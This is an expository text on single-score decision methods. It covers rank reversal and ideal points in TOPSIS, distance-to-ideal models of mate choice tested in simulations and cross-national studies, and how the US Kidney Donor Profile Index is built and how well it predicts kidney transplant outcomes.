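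Among options with the same average mark, closeness gives an uneven one a lower score if that average is above the middle of the scale and a higher score if it is below. This is enough to violate the condition that Shih and colleagues gave. Suppose one flat has marks of 5, 5 and 10 on three traits, another has 10, 0 and 10, and a third has 0, 10 and 0. The first flat beats the second, by 0.634 to 0.586. A new flat then scores 40 on the third trait, whose scale has no fixed top, and rescaling turns the 10s on that trait into 2.5s. The second flat now beats the first, by 0.452 to 0.421, although the two still have equal marks on the third trait. The order reverses because their shared average has fallen from above the middle of the scale to below it.

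Szczęch and Susmaga propose versions of TOPSIS in which the chooser has to decide how much the spread in an option's scores counts, whereas ordinary TOPSIS fixes this in advance. If the spread counts for nothing, the ranking is the same as a weighted sum's.

### Fixing the ideal in advance

Most repairs keep the reference points fixed. *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In 2011, Chen and colleagues had the decision-maker set both points, perhaps from known industry standards. In 2012, María Socorro García-Cascales and María Teresa Lamata added an imaginary best option and an imaginary worst option. In 2019, Renan de Farias Aires and Luciano Ferreira proposed that the decision-maker state the lowest and highest possible values for each trait before ranking, and normalise only by those. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024)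 sets out the steps of this version, known as R-TOPSIS.

Shih and colleagues found that reversals are ruled out only if both points are fixed, and that fixing them is enough. Changing the normalisation or the distance formula alone is not. With a fixed ideal of (10, 10), flat B is 6.4 from the ideal and flat A is 7.1, whether or not the hunter has seen C.

It is hard for the searcher to know where to set the ideal point. Even with marks out of ten, someone has to decide what deserves a ten before seeing the market. Some traits, such as floor area, have no natural maximum. Where a maximum exists, it may be far from anything available. Costa and colleagues give the example of a grading scale from 0 to 100 on which actual grades run from 15 to 40 and 35 counts as very good. Old listings could show what the market usually offers, and some researchers have used historical extremes in this way.

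None of these sources guarantees that every later option will fall inside the limits. Costa and colleagues ask whether the chooser should discard an option that falls outside them or move the limits and risk another reversal. In their method, the chooser sets a veto level and a desired level for each trait. The method drops any option that falls below the veto level on any trait, and it counts any value above the desired level as equal to that level.

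In a demonstration with ten options and four traits, a veto at 20 removed one option. The option that ordinary TOPSIS had ranked third rose to first, and the former leader fell to third. The veto also reset the bottom of every scale. On the first trait, the bottom moved from 58, the lowest value among the ten options, to 20. The weights stayed equal, although the range became wider on three traits and slightly narrower on the fourth. The new ranking is stable, but whether it is better depends on whether the chooser meant equal weights to apply to the new ranges.

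Other methods avoid the same difficulty but require more work. Shih and colleagues describe SPOTIS, which also relies on limits that the user sets, and COMET, in which experts build a set of rules by judging sample combinations of trait values. Three levels on each of six traits already give 729 combinations to judge.

### Which distance

A searcher who has fixed an ideal still has to choose how to combine the shortfalls from it. The usual formulas belong to one family. If the ideal is z, an option has values x and the weights are w, the distance is

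$$d_p = \left(\sum_j \left(w_j\,|z_j - x_j|\right)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 it is the sum of the shortfalls, and with p = 2 it is the straight-line distance. As p grows, it approaches the largest single shortfall. These are the distances of the three flats from (10, 10), with equal weights:

| Flat | Shortfalls | Sum | Straight line | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 7 | 8 | 7.1 | 7 |
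| B | 4 and 5 | 9 | 6.4 | 5 |
| C | 9 and 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A ranks higher by the sum, and B ranks higher by the other two formulas. When no option goes beyond the ideal, the sum of the shortfalls is a constant minus the weighted sum of the marks, so it ranks the flats exactly as a weighted sum would. A larger p makes one bad trait count for more and several mediocre ones for less.

The straight-line distance also turns into a weighted sum if the ideal is far enough away. The squared distance from an ideal of (M, M) to a flat with marks x and y is

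$$2M^2 - 2M(x+y) + x^2 + y^2$$

The first term is the same for every flat. As M grows, the second term, which depends only on x + y, outweighs the last two. The preference between A and B switches at M = 14.5, so a hunter whose ideal is (10, 10) prefers B, while one whose ideal is (15, 15) prefers A. On a graph, flats at equal distance from the ideal lie on a circle around it, and a small piece of a very large circle is almost a straight line, like the lines along which a weighted sum is constant. A distant ideal placed twice as far out on quiet as on space gives quiet twice the weight. Moving the ideal therefore changes the trade-offs between the traits, even if the hunter only meant to aim higher.

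With suitable weights, ranking by the largest shortfall can select any undominated option, even one that no weighted sum selects, such as B. To make B win, the hunter weights each trait by 1 divided by B's shortfall on it, which is 1/4 for space and 1/5 for quiet. Both of B's weighted shortfalls are then 1. Any other flat that scored 1 or less would have to be at least as good as B on both traits, and no such flat exists. A scores 7/5 because of its noise, and C scores 9/4 because of its size. The same method works for any undominated option that falls short of the ideal on every trait.

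This flexibility has a drawback, because the largest shortfall depends on one trait at a time. Flats with marks of (6, 5) and (9, 5) tie at 5 from (10, 10), although the second is better. Adding a small fraction of the summed shortfalls to the largest one breaks such ties. In the aircraft example, Shyur and Shih found that the fourth aircraft never overtook the leader under the largest-gap version of TOPSIS, but that version also tied the leader with an aircraft that the other two formulas ranked third.

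None of the formulas determines when to stop. Squaring every straight-line distance keeps the flats in the same order but changes the gaps between them, which can change the decision to take a flat or wait, just as squaring an ordinal score can. The gaps are a sound basis for deciding when to stop only if they happen to match the hunter's attitude to risk.

### Options beyond the ideal

A distance score can also rank an option below one that it dominates. Suppose the ideal is (7, 7). A flat at (6, 6) is 1.4 away and a flat at (9, 9) is 2.8 away, so the flat that is worse on both traits ranks higher. This cannot happen when the ideal is built from the best values seen, because no option lies beyond it. A fixed ideal prevents rank reversal but allows this fault, unless the chooser places the ideal beyond anything that could turn up.

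Whether rejecting higher values is a fault depends on what the numbers measure. Tversky contrasts money, which everybody wants more of, and pain, which everybody wants less of, with temperature, where people prefer a middle level and differ about which one. If the traits are a bedroom's temperature and the firmness of its mattress, a chooser who likes the middle of both scales is right to reject the high end. Dominance in the usual sense does not apply, because higher values are not better. Psychologists who model partner choice as distance from an ideal have to decide whether people prefer more, less or a middle level of each trait.

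Coombs proposed that preferences peak in the middle because "good things satiate" and "bad things escalate", and with George Avrunin he showed how these two principles produce a single peak. Suppose the first four rooms of a flat add 10, 6, 3 and 1 to its value for a tenant, while the work of cleaning and heating them subtracts 2, 3, 4 and 5. One room then has a net value of 8, two have 11, three have 10 and four have 6, so the tenant's ideal is two rooms.

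The hunter's preference peaks at two rooms only because more rooms mean more upkeep as well as more space. If the hunter lists heating costs as a separate trait and still sets an ideal of two rooms, heating costs count twice. A genuine peak may also be lopsided. Someone who sleeps best at 18 degrees may not mind 15 but be unable to sleep at 21, yet scoring by distance rates both temperatures the same.

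The flats' marks are different because they already measure how good each flat is for space and for quiet, so a 9 is better than a 7 by definition. An ideal of (7, 7) is then only what the hunter hoped for, and penalising a flat for exceeding it is a mistake. This mistake is easy to make in a search. For example, a hunter who froze the ideal at (9, 5) after seeing A and B, to avoid reversals, would later rank a flat at (9, 8) behind A, even though A is the same size and much noisier.

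Capping each mark at the ideal, as Costa and colleagues do with their desired levels, prevents this. The flat at (9, 8) then counts as (9, 5), at distance zero. With capped scores, the hunter can also stop at the first flat with a distance of zero, because no later flat can score better, even if further viewings are free. But all the flats that meet the ideal tie, so a hunter who set modest levels would have no reason to wait for a flat that was better on every trait.

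## Partner choice and the distance-to-ideal model

People notice many traits in a possible partner, such as kindness, looks, humour and income, but they have to accept or reject the whole person. Conroy-Beam and Buss (2016), in *How Are Mate Preferences Linked with Actual Mate Selection?*, propose that people combine these traits by comparing a possible partner with the ideal one they have in mind. Under this model, someone is more attractive the shorter the straight-line distance between their traits and that ideal. Psychologists call the resulting score mate value, and people don't have to calculate it consciously.

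Extra quiet makes a flat better for everyone, but many people want a partner with a middle level of talkativeness or religiosity. A weighted sum cannot represent that preference.

### Seven rules in competition

Conroy-Beam and Buss first tested the proposal in a simulation of evolution with 700 simulated people, or agents. Each agent had 23 traits on a scale from 1 to 7, numbers that represented its preferences, and one of seven rules for calculating its attraction to another agent from that agent's traits.

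| Rule | How it sets attraction | Numbers used per trait | Runs in which it died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Higher the nearer the traits are to the ideal | 1 | 0 of 50 |
| Polynomial | Adds up a curve for each trait, made from the trait, its square and its cube | 4 | 0 of 50 |
| Aspiration | Counts the traits that fall in an acceptable range, then raises the count to the 15th power | 2 | 20 of 50 |
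| Weighted sum | Multiplies each trait by a weight, adds a constant, and sums | 2 | 50 of 50 |
| Weighted sum with thresholds | The same, but zero if any trait is outside its range | 4 | 50 of 50 |
| Distance with thresholds | As for distance, but zero if any trait is outside its range | 3 | 50 of 50 |
| Random | Draws a number at random | 0 | 50 of 50 |

The 15th power makes the aspiration rule very demanding. An agent that meets 22 of the 23 requirements is only about half as attractive as one that meets them all.

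At the start of each run, the model gave every level of every trait a random number of fitness points. A kindness of 3 might be worth seven points and a kindness of 6 only one. The agents could not see these points, so their preferences had to evolve towards the valuable levels.

In each generation, every agent calculated its attraction to every agent of the opposite sex. The model multiplied the two attractions in each possible couple, paired the couple with the highest product, and repeated this with the remaining agents. Agents lost a quarter of a point each time another couple formed before them. Couples with more fitness points had more children, who inherited their parents' traits, preferences and rules, with small random changes to the traits and preferences.

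Conroy-Beam and Buss ran the model 50 times for 200 generations. The distance rule was the most common at the end of every run, with an average of 554 of the 700 agents using it. The polynomial rule came second with 135. The weighted sum disappeared almost at once. Even the random rule did better in the early generations, because agents with random tastes competed less for the same mates.

The researchers gave two reasons for the result. One is that the distance rule needs only one number per trait, so fewer values have to evolve and withstand mutation. The other is that it scores a person as a whole, whereas the other rules score each trait separately and add up the results.

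The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the distance rule ranks people exactly as an additive score with a curve for each trait would. Suppose someone matches an ideal perfectly except for falling 3 short on kindness, so the distance is 3. For someone already 4 away on humour, the same shortfall raises the distance from 4 to 5. It adds 3 in one case and 1 in the other, which is the effect Conroy-Beam and Buss have in mind. But squaring the distances keeps the candidates in the same order, and each squared distance is a sum of one term per trait, so the kindness shortfall adds 9 in both cases. The distance rule therefore has the same independence between traits as the airport study's simple formula.

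This also means that the polynomial rule could have copied the distance rule. For an ideal p and a trait value t, the squared shortfall is

$$(p-t)^2 = p^2 - 2pt + t^2$$

A polynomial agent with weights of 2p on the trait, −1 on its square and 0 on its cube would rank candidates in the same order as a distance agent with ideal p. The polynomial rule lost because evolution had to set four numbers per trait, and a mutation in any of them could spoil the curve. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a distance rule is easy to evolve, but much weaker evidence that it picks better partners than any additive score.

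The weighted sum was handicapped by unnecessary constants. They add the same total to every candidate an agent considers, so they cannot change that agent's ranking, yet they had to evolve along with the weights. They could also disturb the pairing, because an agent with large constants found everyone attractive and so had high products with everybody. A weighted sum with only a weight for each trait would have been a fairer comparison.

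Conroy-Beam and Buss got the same results when they replaced the random fitness points with fitness that rose steadily with each trait. They ran this test because a weighted sum cannot favor a middle level of a trait, so the random points could also have put it at a disadvantage. The distance rule can still work when fitness rises steadily, because the ideals could move far above 7, where a distance score behaves almost like a weighted sum.

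The pairing step also depends on the size of the attraction scores, not just their order. Suppose the partners in one possible couple are at distances of 1 and 4 from each other's ideals, and the partners in another are at 2 and 2.5. If attraction is 1 divided by distance, the products of the partners' attractions are 0.25 and 0.2, so the first couple pairs first. If attraction is 10 minus distance, the products are 54 and 60, so the second couple pairs first. Each person ranks the candidates the same way under both formulas, but different couples form.

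The agents saw all 23 traits of every possible mate without penalty. They were penalised for being paired late, but they never had to accept or refuse someone without knowing who else was available. Conroy-Beam and Buss note that a more restricted search might favour other rules, such as thresholds.

### Couples and their ideals

Conroy-Beam and Buss then tested whether real partners lie near each other's ideals. They used data on 107 newlywed couples in the American Midwest, who described their ideal partner's personality on 40 scales such as "submissive" to "dominant". Each person's actual position on a scale was the average of ratings by that person, their spouse and two interviewers. For each person, the researchers calculated the percentage of other possible partners in the sample who were farther from the ideal than the actual spouse. Random pairing would give about 50 per cent.

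The newlyweds had spouses closer to their ideals than 61 per cent of the alternatives. The figure was 87 per cent in a simulated population of distance agents, 57 per cent in an aspiration population and 53 per cent in a polynomial population. On this measure the newlyweds looked most like the aspiration agents, but in the raw distance between ideal and spouse they looked more like the distance agents.

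Conroy-Beam and Buss suspected that personality scales were too narrow because they left out age, looks and money. They recruited two online samples of 259 and 294 people in long-term relationships and asked about 27 traits, including these three. This time, the actual partners were closer to participants' ideals than 83 per cent of the alternatives in the first sample and 81 per cent in the second.

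The second and third samples also differed from the first because the newlyweds had described their ideal partner, while the online participants rated how important each trait was, from "irrelevant" to "indispensable". Zhao, Sidari and colleagues (2024), in *Speed-Dating and Simulation Data Explain the Discrepancy*, point out that it makes no sense to measure distance from an importance rating, because the rating isn't a desired level of the trait. Someone who considers dominance irrelevant rates its importance as 1. If their partner is very dominant and scores 7, the calculated gap is 6, even though the person doesn't mind.

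The online participants also described their own partners, so a happy person might have seen a closer match to their ideal than an outsider would. Conroy-Beam and Buss replied that in the newlywed sample the match was weaker when they used only people's own reports. They also found that people whose traits were nearer the other sex's average ideal tended to have partners nearer their own ideal. The correlation was modest, with a magnitude of 0.21, and a similar one appeared in the simulated distance population but not in the polynomial one. Self-deception would not obviously produce that pattern.

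### The 45-country study

Conroy-Beam, Buss and colleagues (2019), in *Contrasting Computational Models of Mate Preference Integration Across 45 Countries*, extended the test to 14,487 people. Participants rated an ideal partner, themselves and their actual partner, if they had one, on five traits: kindness, intelligence, health, physical attractiveness and financial prospects. The distance calculation weighted all five equally.

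The researchers converted distances to a scale on which 10 means the partner matches the ideal exactly. National averages ran from 7.7 in Turkey to 9.1 in Malaysia, and the population simulated with the distance model averaged 8.1. In every country, people with higher mate value had partners closer to their ideals, set higher standards, and had partners with higher mate value.

To compare rules, the team simulated eight kinds of mating market. Six used different rules for attraction, including the distance rule, a weighted sum, a polynomial and aspirations. In the other two, agents paired at random, and in one of these they then moved their ideals 90 per cent of the way towards their partner. For each market, the team fitted a statistical model that predicted three things from an agent's own mate value: how well its partner matched its ideal, how high its standards were, and its partner's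 mate value. They then used the fitted models to predict the same things for the human participants.

The researchers compared the markets under nine combinations of mutation rate and selection strength, and the distance market's predictions correlated best with the human data in all nine. Its average error was the smallest in six combinations. In the three with the lowest mutation rate, it tied with that of the market in which agents adjusted their ideals afterwards, which predicted the average match correctly but none of the relationships between the variables. The distance market also fitted best when each agent saw only a random part of the population, and when the researchers used couples for whom they had both partners' ratings.

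The authors acknowledge that in all these comparisons they measured mate value as distance from an ideal, even in markets whose agents did not choose by distance. For a weighted-sum agent, they took the ideal to be the most attractive level of each trait, which is always one end of the scale.

Suppose an agent gives kindness a weight of 10 and humour a weight of 0.1, so its ideal becomes 7 on both. A candidate with a kindness of 7 and a humour of 1 scores 70.1, and one with a kindness of 4 and a humour of 7 scores 40.7. The agent rightly prefers the first. But the first candidate is 6 away from the supposed ideal and the second is only 3 away, so the agent's better choice counts as the worse match.

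The researchers wanted to judge each rule by its own definition of mate value, but the questionnaire was too short to collect the importance ratings and acceptable ranges this would have required. Their result is a good reason to think that human couples resemble a market of distance choosers when both are described in terms of distance. It does not show how well a weighted sum would do if judged by its own definition of mate value.

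### The desirability confound

Another problem with the five traits in the 45-country study is that nearly everybody wants a partner who is kind, intelligent and healthy. Such a partner is close to almost anyone's ideal and is also likely to make them happy. A short distance from the ideal could therefore correlate with satisfaction even if people's personal ideals made no difference.

Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, designed a study to separate the two. They asked 10,358 people in 43 countries to rate how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner. Participants then rated their current partner on the same traits or, if single, the person they most wanted to be with. Finally, they answered six questions about how they felt about that person.

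For each participant, the usual method correlates their 35 ideals with the 35 ratings of the partner. A high correlation means the partner is strongest on the traits the participant wants most. A simple example uses four traits and an imaginary participant, Ann, and assumes that the average person's ideal and the average partner have the same values.

| Trait | Average | Ann's ideal | Ann's partner | Ideal minus average | Partner minus average |
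|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 | +1 |
| Funny | 8 | 7 | 9 | −1 | +1 |
| Religious | 5 | 7 | 3 | +2 | −2 |
| Quarrelsome | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

The raw correlation between Ann's ideal and her partner is high, at 0.70, because both are kind and funny and neither is quarrelsome, which is what most people want. Ann's ideal differs from other people's mainly in religion, and her partner is the opposite of what she wants on that trait. The correction subtracts the averages before correlating, which leaves only what is distinctive about Ann's ideal and about her partner. The correlation then becomes −0.83.

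In the full sample, Eastwick and colleagues found that people one standard deviation higher in raw match were 0.37 standard deviations higher in romantic interest. Straight-line distance predicted interest about as well, with a standardised effect of −0.31, which is negative because longer distances go with weaker feelings. With the correction, the effect of matching fell to 0.19.

The team also compared each partner with the whole sample's average ideal instead of the participant's own. This match predicted feelings with an effect of 0.37, the same as the match with people's own ideals. When the team put both measures into one analysis, general desirability kept an effect of 0.34, while the effect of distinctive matching dropped to 0.11.

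These figures undermine the use of distance results as evidence for a personal ideal, because a common ideal would predict nearly as much. They do not count against a single score, since one common ranking could describe much of people's taste if most of them agree about what makes a good partner.

The corrected figure also measures something slightly different from the distance rule. A correlation measures only the pattern of ratings, so a partner rated 5, 3 and 1 matches an ideal of 9, 7 and 5 perfectly, although the straight-line distance between them is almost 7. Eastwick and colleagues did not calculate a corrected distance, so 0.19 shows how much of the raw match was general desirability, but not the exact size of the effect for distance.

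Some of the study's other findings are relevant to building a score by asking people what they want. Participants ranked being a good lover twelfth among the 35 traits, but it was the best predictor of their romantic interest. They ranked confidence 17th, but it was 26th as a predictor. Traits also affected people's interest hardly any more when they said they cared more about them. On average, a trait had an effect of 0.27 on romantic interest, and the effect was only 0.04 larger for someone whose ideal for that trait was one standard deviation higher. The largest exception was religion, where the increase was 0.13 and people's ideals differ widely.

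Even a score with the right weights might miss most of what people respond to. Romantic feeling varies partly because some people are easier to please and partly because some are more widely liked. Research on who likes whom suggests that more than half of the variation is particular to the two people involved. Eastwick and colleagues estimate that distinctive matching on all 35 traits explains 2 to 4 per cent of this pair-specific variation. A searcher who scores people from a list of traits would still have to meet them to learn the rest.

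### Weights or ideals

In 2020 Brandner and colleagues tested more directly whether people add up weighted traits or compare candidates with an ideal. They asked participants for their preferences in several forms, including ideal levels, minimum levels and importance, and then had them choose between two imaginary partners at a time. A weighted sum predicted the choices best, but an unweighted sum and straight-line distance from the ideal did almost as well.

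The narrow gap is expected because few candidates exceed ideals that are near the top of the scale, so distances and sums rank most pairs alike. Such choices give good evidence that some single score predicts people's decisions about profiles, but less evidence about the form of that score.

Conroy-Beam, Walter and Duarte, in *What is a Mate Preference?*, objected that real people choose among many candidates while rivals do the same. They tried to reconstruct actual couples by creating a simulated double of each member of about 520 American couples, with that person's traits and preferences, and putting all the doubles into one mating market. Each double divided its effort among the candidates in proportion to their mate value, then gradually concentrated on those who returned its interest. They ran the market under 19 rules and counted how many of the real couples re-formed under each.

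Random pairing would reunite about one couple in the sample. Pairing by the sum of absolute shortfalls from the ideal reunited 41 per cent of couples, and pairing by straight-line distance reunited 37 per cent. The best threshold rule reunited 10 per cent and the weighted sum 6 per cent. In a second sample of 295 younger couples, who had been together for a median of three years, the two distance rules each reunited about 27 per cent.

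The team had tested the method on simulated populations whose true rule they knew. It always distinguished a weighted sum from a distance rule or a threshold rule, but it was less reliable at distinguishing one distance formula from another. The formula using absolute shortfalls did best in the first sample, but this is weak evidence that it is the right one.

The absolute-shortfall rule is additive, since it gives each trait a score that peaks at the ideal and adds up the scores. The comparison was therefore mostly between scores that peak at an ideal and scores that always rise with the trait. The 16 traits included age and religiosity, and a weighted sum of trait values cannot represent a preference for someone of similar age or religiosity. Age seems to have helped the distance rules considerably. The team attributes the lower success in the younger sample to its narrower mix of people,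 particularly in age. When they mixed each newer couple into a random set of the older ones, the method reunited 55 per cent of the newer couples.

People's ideals may also have drifted towards their partners during the relationship, in which case a distance rule would pick out the partner for that reason alone. Half the couples in the first sample had been together for more than 27 years. Importance ratings don't point to the partner in this way. The researchers adjusted for drift using an estimate from an earlier study that had followed people into relationships. The adjustment made little difference except to improve the minimum-threshold rules, but it relied on a single study, and the researchers agree that the best test would measure ideals before people meet.

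### Three-minute dates

Speed-dating comes closer to that test, because the participants have no relationship to defend. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,145 psychology students at the University of Queensland, who each had three-minute conversations with two to five people. After each conversation, they rated the other person on nine traits and on overall attractiveness. They described their ideal partners at the end of the session, so the dates could still have influenced their answers.

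The team looked at importance and desired level separately. On four of the nine traits (kindness, intelligence, confidence and creativity), students who called a trait more important gave it more weight when judging attractiveness. The 561 students who had reported desired levels tended to find people more attractive the closer those people were to their ideal on facial looks, intelligence or funniness. All of these effects were small.

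Zhao and colleagues argue that effects should be small if people judge partners on many traits. If nine independent traits matter equally, each accounts for only a ninth of the differences in attractiveness, and one person's particular preference for one of them accounts for even less. They simulated dates and showed that the link between any single stated preference and actual attraction weakens as the number of traits grows. Failing to find a link for one trait is therefore weak evidence that people have no overall score.

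Measures that pool all the traits should avoid this difficulty. The team tried the raw match, the corrected match, straight-line distance and a weighted sum. All four predicted attractiveness, but after further checks, including shuffling the data to see what chance would produce, the researchers concluded that the links were probably statistical artefacts. If so, neither a distance nor a weighted sum built from the students' stated preferences helped predict whom a particular student would like.

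Eastwick and colleagues got a similarly mixed result when they questioned a separate group of Americans twice, about three and a half months apart. Among 189 people who were single at first but had a partner the second time, the ideals they had reported while single predicted their feelings for that partner, with a corrected effect of 0.24. Among 687 who were still single, the effect on feelings for the person they most desired was 0.01.

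### The search behind the couple

Data on couples record who ended up together, but not whom each person met, in what order, or who turned whom down. In the newlywed study, the "alternatives" were other newlyweds, and a participant may never have met any of them. Some badly matched couples will also have separated before researchers could recruit them.

This makes it hard to infer from the percentages how people choose. If people meet candidates in random order and each takes the first one among the nearest third to their ideal, their partners will on average be closer to it than 83 per cent of the population, because the partners' positions spread evenly over that third. The average is the same if each person instead meets five candidates, can go back to any of them, and picks the nearest.

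The two groups have the same ideals and the same distance score, and they match the first online sample equally well. But one group accepts the first candidate who meets a fixed standard and cannot return to earlier ones, while the other looks at a fixed number of candidates and then chooses. The newlyweds' 61 per cent would fit people who rejected only the 22 per cent of candidates farthest from their ideals and married the first acceptable person they met. It would also fit choosy people who were refused by the candidates nearest their ideals.

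The simulations do not fill this gap, because their agents see everyone at once or, in the 2019 check, a random subset at once. None of them has to decide about one candidate before meeting the next. A person who knows their ideal and can judge how far each new acquaintance is from it still needs to know how often they will meet someone closer, and whether that person will accept them.

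## A single quality score for donor kidneys

Records of kidney transplantation in the United States show which options came up, in what order, and which ones the chooser turned down, information that data on couples lack. About 94,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney at any time, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026), and 15,274 people became kidney donors after their deaths in 2025. When a kidney becomes available, a computer ranks the compatible patients by priority, and the kidney is offered to each in turn. Each patient's transplant team must accept or decline quickly because a kidney deteriorates outside the body. A team that declines can rarely get the same kidney back. Its patient usually waits for another offer while on dialysis, which does part of the kidneys' work of cleaning the blood.

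Since 2012 every offer has come with a score called the Kidney Donor Profile Index, or KDPI. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national allocation system, calculates it from facts about the donor alone. The score ranges from 0 to 100 per cent, and lower is better.

### From eight traits to a percentile

The index grew out of a risk formula that Panduranga Rao and colleagues published in 2009. They based it on US transplants from 1995 to 2005 and 14 traits of the donor or the operation, according to *Deceased Donor Characteristics and Kidney Transplant Outcomes*. OPTN kept only the ten donor traits, because a team often doesn't know the other four when an offer arrives. A revision in October 2024 cut the list to eight.

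Rao and colleagues used a Cox regression, a standard method for analysing how long things last. It assumes that each donor trait multiplies the rate at which working transplanted kidneys fail at any moment by a constant, so a trait that raises the risk by 20 per cent in the first year also raises it by 20 per cent in the tenth. For each failure, the method calculates the probability under the formula that this kidney, rather than any other still working, would be the next to fail. It then picks the constants that make the whole sequence of failures most likely.

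OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI)* (2024) gives the current constants as amounts to add up:

| Donor trait | Amount added |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.0092 for each year above 40, and a further 0.0067 for each year above 50 |
| Height | −0.0557 for each 10 cm above 170 cm |
| Weight | 0.0333 for each 5 kg below 80 kg |
| High blood pressure | 0.1106 |
| Diabetes | 0.2577 |
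| Death from a stroke | 0.0743 |
| Creatinine | 0.2128 for each mg/dL above 1, and almost nothing more above 1.5 |
| Donation after the heart stopped | 0.1966 |

Age below 40, height below 170 cm and creatinine below 1 count in the opposite direction, and donors under 18 get a further reduction for age. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood.

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the total gives the donor's risk relative to a reference donor aged 40. Dividing this relative risk by that of the median donor from a recent year gives the Kidney Donor Risk Index, or KDRI. A KDRI of 1.28 means that the kidney's estimated risk of failure at any moment is 28 per cent higher than that of a kidney from the median donor. A table converts the KDRI into the KDPI, the percentage of that year's donors with a lower risk.

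The total is a weighted sum, so it has the additive form from the airport study, though the slopes for age, weight and creatinine change at certain values. The airport analysts had to ask an official for the constants. Rao and colleagues could estimate theirs from data because they had one outcome to predict, the survival of the transplanted kidney. Choosing that outcome still required a judgment, but the relative weights of traits such as diabetes and age then came from the data.

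### Two donors with nearly the same score

Suppose two donors each weigh 80 kg, are 170 cm tall, and have a creatinine level of 1. Neither died of a stroke or donated after the heart stopped. One is a healthy 60-year-old and the other is a 40-year-old with diabetes.

The older donor's total is 20 × 0.0092 for the years above 40 plus 10 × 0.0067 for the years above 50, or 0.251. The diabetic donor's total is 0.2577, the amount for diabetes alone. In OPTN's *KDRI to KDPI Mapping Table* for donors from 2023, the median donor's relative risk is 1.309.

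| Donor | Total | Relative risk | KDRI | KDPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, aged 60 | 0.2510 | 1.285 | 0.982 | 48% |
| Diabetic, aged 40 | 0.2577 | 1.294 | 0.988 | 49% |

Twenty years of donor age and a chronic disease count almost equally in the score. OPTN warns clinicians not to count a trait twice. If two donors have the same KDPI and one had high blood pressure, they shouldn't expect that donor's kidney to fail sooner, because the score already includes blood pressure.

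Converting the KDRI to a percentile, the KDPI, keeps the order of the donors but loses the size of the gaps between them. Moving from 10 to 20 per cent raises the KDRI by about 0.08, from 80 to 90 per cent by 0.19, and from 89 to 99 per cent by 0.52. A team that treated every ten points as equal would badly underestimate the differences at the top of the scale. Because the KDPI is only an ordinal score, the team has to convert it into something like expected years of function to decide when to stop.

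The percentile also depends on who else donates. OPTN rebuilds the table each year. OPTN (2025) noted that the median donor age rose from 45 to 48 between 2023 and 2024, and that more donors had diabetes or high blood pressure. When the typical donor is less healthy, the same kidney gets a better percentile. Unlike rescaling the distance scores with every new option, updating the table never reverses the order of two donors, because the new table applies to both, but it can move a donor across a fixed cutoff.

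### Race and hepatitis C

Until October 2024 the formula also counted whether the donor was Black and whether the donor had hepatitis C. According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, the original coefficient for race raised a Black donor's estimated risk by 19.6 per cent over that of an otherwise identical donor. On the 2023 table, multiplying the healthy 60-year-old's KDRI by 1.196 would move the kidney from 48 to 68 per cent, which is in line with the OPTN (2024) figure of up to 20 points for each factor.

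The race coefficient reflected a difference in average outcomes in the old data, but nobody had established its cause. Some researchers have proposed replacing it with a test for variants of the APOL1 gene, though later studies disagreed about how well the gene predicts failure. Hepatitis C now matters less because modern antiviral drugs cure most infections, and kidneys from infected donors do about as well as others.

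Statisticians therefore estimated the formula again without the two traits, using data on first-time adult recipients of a single kidney from 2018 to 2021 (Miller 2025, *Updating the kidney donor risk index*). OPTN (2025) reported that within six months of the change, the median KDPI of Black donors had fallen from 69 to 58 per cent. Because percentiles must average about 50, other donors' scores rose, so their kidneys got worse ratings without having changed.

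### How well the score predicts

OPTN estimates that, among single kidneys transplanted between 2012 and 2022, 80 per cent of those with a KDPI of 20 were still working after five years, compared with 66 per cent at a KDPI of 80 and 43 per cent at 99. These figures count a patient's death as a failure of the kidney. The score separates kidneys less well in the middle of the range, where five-year survival was slightly higher at a KDPI of 50 (76.0 per cent) than at 40 (75.3 per cent).

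The c-statistic is a common measure of how accurate such predictions are. When one of two recipients loses the new kidney before the other, it is the chance that the one who lost it first had the donor with the worse score. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect score would give 1. The KDPI has a c-statistic of about 0.60, which OPTN calls only moderately predictive. The difference between 48 and 49 per cent in the example is therefore meaningless, although the difference between 20 and 90 is not.

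The formula leaves out much of what matters, including damage to one of a donor's two kidneys and the risk of passing on an infection or a cancer. It also leaves out biopsy results, since surgeons don't biopsy every kidney. Heather Thiessen Philbrook and colleagues found that combining markers in the donor's urine with the KDPI improved predictions, as HealthDay's *Biomarkers Plus Kidney Donor Profile Index Improve Prediction of Concordant Allograft Outcomes* (2026) reported.

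### Whether the label caused discards

A kidney is discarded if every team declines it. *Fixing a Mismatch*, a 2025 article, blames the KDPI for discards of usable kidneys. It reports that teams discard fewer than 10 per cent of kidneys with a KDPI under 20 but sometimes more than half of those with a high KDPI. These rates don't show whether the index is to blame, because surgeons would discard more of the worst kidneys even without a score.

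In 2016, Sunjae Bae and colleagues tested whether showing the score affected discards by comparing the two years before it appeared on offers with the two years after. Before 2012, teams saw only whether a donor met "expanded criteria", a yes-or-no category for donors aged 60 or over and for those in their fifties with at least two other risk factors. The overall discard rate was about 18 per cent in both periods. But the odds of discard rose by about 42 per cent for kidneys that counted as standard under the old category and had a KDPI above 85 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 89 per cent.

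That pattern suggests that a bad score can lead teams to decline a kidney they would once have accepted, but the affected group was small. A before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out other changes in the same years as the cause.

Surgeons have other reasons to refuse these kidneys. *Degree of Glomerulosclerosis in Procurement Kidney Biopsies from Marginal Donor Kidneys* covers 22,006 kidneys with a KDPI above 85 per cent, of which teams discarded 48.5 per cent. They discarded 33.6 per cent of the kidneys whose biopsy showed scarring in at most a tenth of the filtering units, and 77.4 per cent of those with scarring in more than a fifth. All of these kidneys had the same kind of label, so the label cannot explain the difference. The biopsy result may also be a misleading label, because specialists disagree about how useful biopsies are.

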